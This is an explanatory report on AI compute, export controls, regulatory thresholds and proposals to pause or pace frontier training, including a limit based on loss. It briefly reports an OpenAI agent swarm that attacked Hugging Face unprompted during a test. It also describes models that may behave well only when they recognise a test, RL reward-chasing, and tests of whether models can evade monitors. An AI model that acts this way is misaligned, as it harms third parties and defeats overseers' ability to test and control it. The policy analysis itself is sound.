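| Who argues for it | Mertens and colleagues | SemiAnalysis | Pilz and colleagues, as a possibility | Gundlach and colleagues, through diminishing returns |

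The evidence so far suggests that AI progress has depended on both compute and ideas. Leaders need enormous compute to reach a new capability first, and followers need much less to reproduce it. AI-led research is most likely to break this pattern, since it could speed up the leaders without giving followers anything to copy.

### What chip controls can do

The United States has tried to preserve its advantage in compute by restricting exports. In October 2022 it limited China's access to the most powerful AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that these restrictions and the launch of ChatGPT a month later shocked Chinese developers, who then began releasing their own models, many with open weights.

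Chinese companies still train with much less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the larger Chinese runs, and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though both numbers are speculative. The difference in results is smaller. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the export controls, so these figures can't show how well the controls worked.

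Fogelson and colleagues argue that controls delay a country's progress on measures that have an upper limit, but can keep it behind permanently on measures that have none. China could soon have a model that writes routine code as well as anyone needs, for example, yet remain behind on months-long research projects. By the formula above, cutting a developer's compute to a tenth delays the developer by 10 months to 2.1 years if its compute then stays fixed.

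Controls also affect how much AI a country can run. A Chinese company with an excellent model but few chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer automated researchers. This would matter most if AI did the research. Downloading a model's weights doesn't solve the problem, because the user still needs chips to run it.

The restrictions have not kept Chinese AI out of other markets. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI systems. The ranking counts tokens rather than money, and OpenRouter's customers don't represent the whole market because they can switch easily and care about price. But most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and a state that wants AI without depending on an American company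 can now run a Chinese model on its own computers.

### Laws that count training compute

Governments have also used compute to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

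Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why lawmakers like such thresholds. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find the companies involved and prepare before a model is finished. The rules then apply only to a few rich developers. This approach assumes that models become powerful through more pretraining compute.

That assumption has become much weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with less compute than the European threshold and GPT-4 with twice the threshold, even though Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the ECI. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would also have been below the old American limit. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it has high-impact capabilities, but somebody first has to notice the model and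 test it.

Lowering the threshold over time to keep covering the same ability would create a different problem, because the law would apply to more and more developers, including small ones that the original threshold was supposed to spare. If efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years.

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens these thresholds further, because a limit on training compute doesn't limit how long a model reasons afterwards. By the rough exchange rate given earlier, 1,000 times the reasoning improves a model as much as 100 times the pretraining, so a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute needs about 32 times as much reasoning to match a larger one. That is too expensive for a service with millions of users, but it may cost very little for someone who wants to find one serious software flaw.

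Caputo suggests monitoring several inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms, and requiring developers to disclose more. Gundlach and colleagues similarly think that restricting total compute may not stop frontier abilities from spreading. Training compute is still useful for identifying the few companies most likely to produce something new, but it is a poor guide to what everybody else can do a year later. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models also miss some of this spread, because they reportedly don't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

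### Who decides what AI is for?

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the debate about AI focuses too much on conflicts between humans and machines. In his view, AI systems maximise some measurable goal, and the important conflicts are between people who want different goals. For example, an employer may use AI to reject job applicants who seem likely to join a union. A more accurate system would harm those applicants more.

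Kasy (2025) argues in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* that whoever controls the inputs to AI (data, compute, expertise and energy) chooses its goals. He calls these inputs the "means of prediction". Scaling laws helped concentrate them, because companies concluded from these laws that clever algorithms would not be enough to win and that they had to buy data and compute on a vast scale. Universities and other non-commercial groups could no longer compete.

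He doesn't think giving people property rights over their own data would solve this. Suppose a health insurer pays volunteers for their medical records, and technical safeguards prevent it from learning anything about a particular volunteer. The insurer can still learn which publicly visible traits predict a disease, then refuse to cover everyone who has them, including people who never shared any data.

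Kasy therefore wants those affected by an AI system to have a collective say in its goals. One method is sortition, in which a randomly chosen group of citizens meets, studies the matter and decides, much like a jury. Another is liquid democracy, in which people vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust. He says ordinary people can debate an AI system's goals without understanding the technical details.

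The spread of open-weight models weakens one part of this argument. If a competent model is free to download, controlling the largest data centres no longer gives a company control over every use of AI. An assembly in one country also can't set goals for a model that people have copied around the world. Kasy doesn't explain how such an assembly would make a powerful company or a foreign state obey.

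But cheap models don't resolve his main concern. An employer that switches from OpenAI to a free Chinese model becomes less dependent on OpenAI, but the applicants it screens have no more say than before. Democratic control may be easier to establish over particular uses of AI, such as hiring or insurance, than over compute, because a regulator can inspect and fine an employer but can't recall a downloaded model.

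## Should developers stop scaling and use the models they have?

In an AI summer harvest, people would keep using today's models while developers stop or sharply slow the training of stronger ones. Supporters think the economy needs years to absorb a new model, which developers can replace within months. If so, slower training would do little economic harm and would give researchers and lawmakers time to catch up. Regulators, for example, would find it easier to write rules for hiring or insurance software if the models behind it stopped changing every few months.

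The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause, during which laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. It also called for governments to set up new regulators and track large pools of computing power. Its signatories noted that society had held back other technologies, including human cloning and changes to inherited genes. These are weak precedents, because hardly anyone was earning money from human cloning when governments restricted it.

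Cleo Nardo, who proposed the name "AI summer harvest", thought the economy would need five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of the first ChatGPT. Even if that is right, better models can add a lot in the meantime. If developers had stopped in March 2023, businesses would still be using GPT-4, whose time horizon was about 3.5 minutes. However well they adapted, it could not have done the longer jobs that newer models can do, and Anthropic's revenue shows how much customers will pay for those. A harvest that began now might sacrifice less, because today's models may have many uses that businesses haven't found yet. But it would still hurt investors who paid for data centres on the assumption that revenue would keep multiplying.

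### A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that the largest training runs should grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes five years, compared with about 17 months at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured. Nardo wanted a number that governments and companies could agree on even if they disagreed about policy, like the 2°C target for the climate.

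The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2022, so in year y the largest permitted run is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP

The next table applies this formula to three models. Nardo calculated the date for GPT-4, and the other two dates follow from Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | When the limit would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | March 2029 |
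| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Mid-2035 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Late 2025 |

A limit on compute alone would have delayed Grok 4 by ten years but not affected Kimi K2.5, even though Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4. Nardo tried to fix this by limiting effective compute, which accounts for better methods as well as more chips.

This makes the target much stricter than it sounds. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute a developer may use must fall by almost half each year. By January 2026 the limit would have been about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Based on the published Chinchilla constants, developers under this limit would remove about 7% of the reducible loss each year, compared with about 34% if compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold.

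Some readers objected that a ceiling below GPT-4 would make every other developer a second-class participant until 2029. Nardo replied that a fixed date in the past gives nobody a reason to drag out negotiations in the hope of a higher starting point. But a past date also makes the ceiling harder to accept for companies already above it.

### What a pause could make worse

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training, so unused computing power would build up. Developers could use this "hardware overhang" all at once when the pause ended. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, the first run after a two-year pause could be 25 times as large as the last one before it. On the published Chinchilla constants, this would remove about 39% of the reducible loss in a single step, instead of 22% in each of two yearly steps, and researchers could not study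 the model in between.

Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, so the overhang might be smaller than this. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. One reader of Nardo's proposal suggested letting training compute grow slightly faster than hardware improves, which would use up the overhang slowly. Nardo's doubling time of 18 months seems to do this, since Moore's law doubles the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. But once better methods count towards the limit, permitted compute shrinks while hardware improves, and the overhang grows every year.

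A pause might also end with many more developers able to train strong models. A commenter on *AI Summer Harvest* feared there could be hundreds or thousands instead of a handful. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $57 million in two years.

Much of this spread would happen even without a pause. Epoch AI counted one notable model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections may be too high, given how little compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. But if the leaders paused, then by the time others caught up, the leaders would no longer have a stronger model with which to find and fix the weaknesses that newcomers could exploit.

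#### Does safety research need stronger models?

The same commenter on the harvest proposal argued that some behaviour appears only in larger models, so nobody can study it until those models exist. The commenter added that most early research on keeping AI under control had been of little use for language models, so a freeze might produce years of work on the wrong kind of system. Another commenter answered that people should learn to train puppies before they try to train wolves, even if few of the lessons carry over.

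Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with the objection as it applied in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the risks of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If he is right, this argument for a pause has become stronger as models have improved, although a freeze would still prevent research on whatever appears next.

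#### What would China do?

A slowdown in one country helps its rivals only if they can keep making progress without that country's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

The second figure is based on compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Training on American models' outputs seems to let the Chinese companies make up about half of that lead. The estimate implies that followers' effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to what fivefold growth in chips and threefold growth in efficiency would give. Halving the American companies' compute would then shorten the 13-month lead to just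 under ten months, by the catch-up formula used earlier.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies held finished models back for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the real gap might not shrink. But the evidence on copying is thin, and Anthropic claims that its new safeguards have already cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If that is right, an American slowdown would deprive Chinese developers of less. A two-year pause would also be longer than every estimate of the lead.

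### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a harvest. He calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants them to continue at a slower rate, which he calls pacing. In his September essay, he links the term "pacing" to a letter that employees of AI companies published in July.

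Two developments had persuaded him by September. AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
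- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while keeping their export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let an authority block the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), another proposal would make a company that trained a much stronger model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the authority could extend the wait.

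A waiting period would limit the self-sustaining speed-up described earlier. In that example, successive gains took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. With a 90-day wait after each gain, they would take about 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and no cycle could be shorter than three months. The wait would not limit how much each model improved on the last.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may use the new model for safety research. Between July and October, it finished three of the internal models that METR examined, so 14 days would be a modest part of each cycle. A wait of 60 to 90 days would exceed some of the gaps between those models, so a model might be unable to help with its successor at all.

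Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). No security incident prompted the delay. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues.

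Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The delay is much less substantial for society, since if time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause four times as long, from every developer at once.

### A common limit on loss

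OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to limit scaling when he published his company's loss curve in November. OpenAI and its rivals would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated safety milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

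Pachocki thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently has in mathematics. He doubts that safety research would keep up. He also expects stronger models to notice more often when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the post. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

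Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. One is the gap between loss and ability discussed earlier. Because reinforcement learning (RL) barely changes the loss, a high loss doesn't show that a model is weak.

Developers could also manipulate a model's measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A developer could do this less obviously by training a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a probability of one in a billion to tokens that make up 1% of the test. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of 20.7, and the average would rise to about 0.96, worse than GPT-4's.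 A little further training might undo the change. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and try such further training themselves.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier RL. If the tasks used in RL reward the wrong thing, a model can learn to chase scores instead of doing what people want. According to IT之家, the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, compared with 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5. This fits his concern, but Kaplan acknowledges that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so Fable 5.2 may behave better only when it is being tested.

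He would combine several measures instead:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- auditors inside the companies, who can check these numbers on unreleased models
- a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor

Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen and colleagues published an analysis of a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They don't think comparing models between companies is a serious obstacle, since a third party could build a shared test. They worry more that today's base models may be good enough for RL alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could find ways around the limit.

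They also expect an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods that their companies were not allowed to use at full scale. A company could apply all of these methods at once if the agreement broke down, and in the meantime a spy or departing employee could give them to someone else. Other ways of slowing down have similar problems. Companies that move chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and those that delay releases accumulate stronger models in private.

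Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would gain time now and give companies an agreement they could improve. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That restriction would be harder to enforce, since a researcher can test many ideas on small models that use little compute.

### Whom would each limit stop?

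Limits on compute, loss and capability would each stop different developers. The next table applies one hypothetical limit of each kind to models whose figures appear earlier. AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Limit | Models it would have stopped | Models it would have allowed | When a developer knows the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5, most Claude models released in 2026 | Before training |
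| A loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's code | GPT-4.5, MAI-2 Base | GPT-4o, o1, o3 | During or after pretraining |
| An AECI score of 145 | o3 | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 | After all training |

A compute limit restricts companies that rely on very large training runs. It is the easiest kind of limit to check in advance, but, like the legal thresholds described earlier, it becomes less effective as methods improve. Anthropic would have lost little under such a limit in 2026.

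A loss limit restricts whoever has the best base model, whether it came from more chips or better methods, so better methods don't weaken the limit. Developers can also use scaling laws to estimate when a planned run will cross it. But a company with strong RL can still improve its models under the limit, as the case of o3 shows.

A capability limit covers every route to a strong model, including copying. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's public index, so a limit of 145 on that index would have stopped it even though its training compute was small. But nobody can measure a model until it exists, and by then somebody could steal it. A company could also get a low score by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

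Compute is therefore a suitable measure for deciding which training runs need advance approval, and capability for deciding what a company may do with a finished model. Loss falls between the two, so it is useful as a warning but weak as the only limit.

### Objections to the companies' pauses

The technology blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's next training run and may not see when it begins, and that Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough to continue. The company kept selling new products in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

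Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where it listed the decision among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches objects that the company later presented the same delay as leadership on safety, but accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in it carry legal penalties. It is weaker evidence of future restraint because, according to Mowshowitz, it states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

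Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they had enough access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, which leaves his claim that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees little argument for that claim in Amodei's essay.

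Other critics think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that established companies would write the rules and shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports his comments, adds that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small start-ups would escape most of the cost unless they were trying to reach the frontier.

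President Trump also rejects slowing down. In September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. But the White House published an accord with the industry that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Without that support, American developers can publish their losses and invite evaluators in, but each will mostly have to decide for itself when to stop and restart training.
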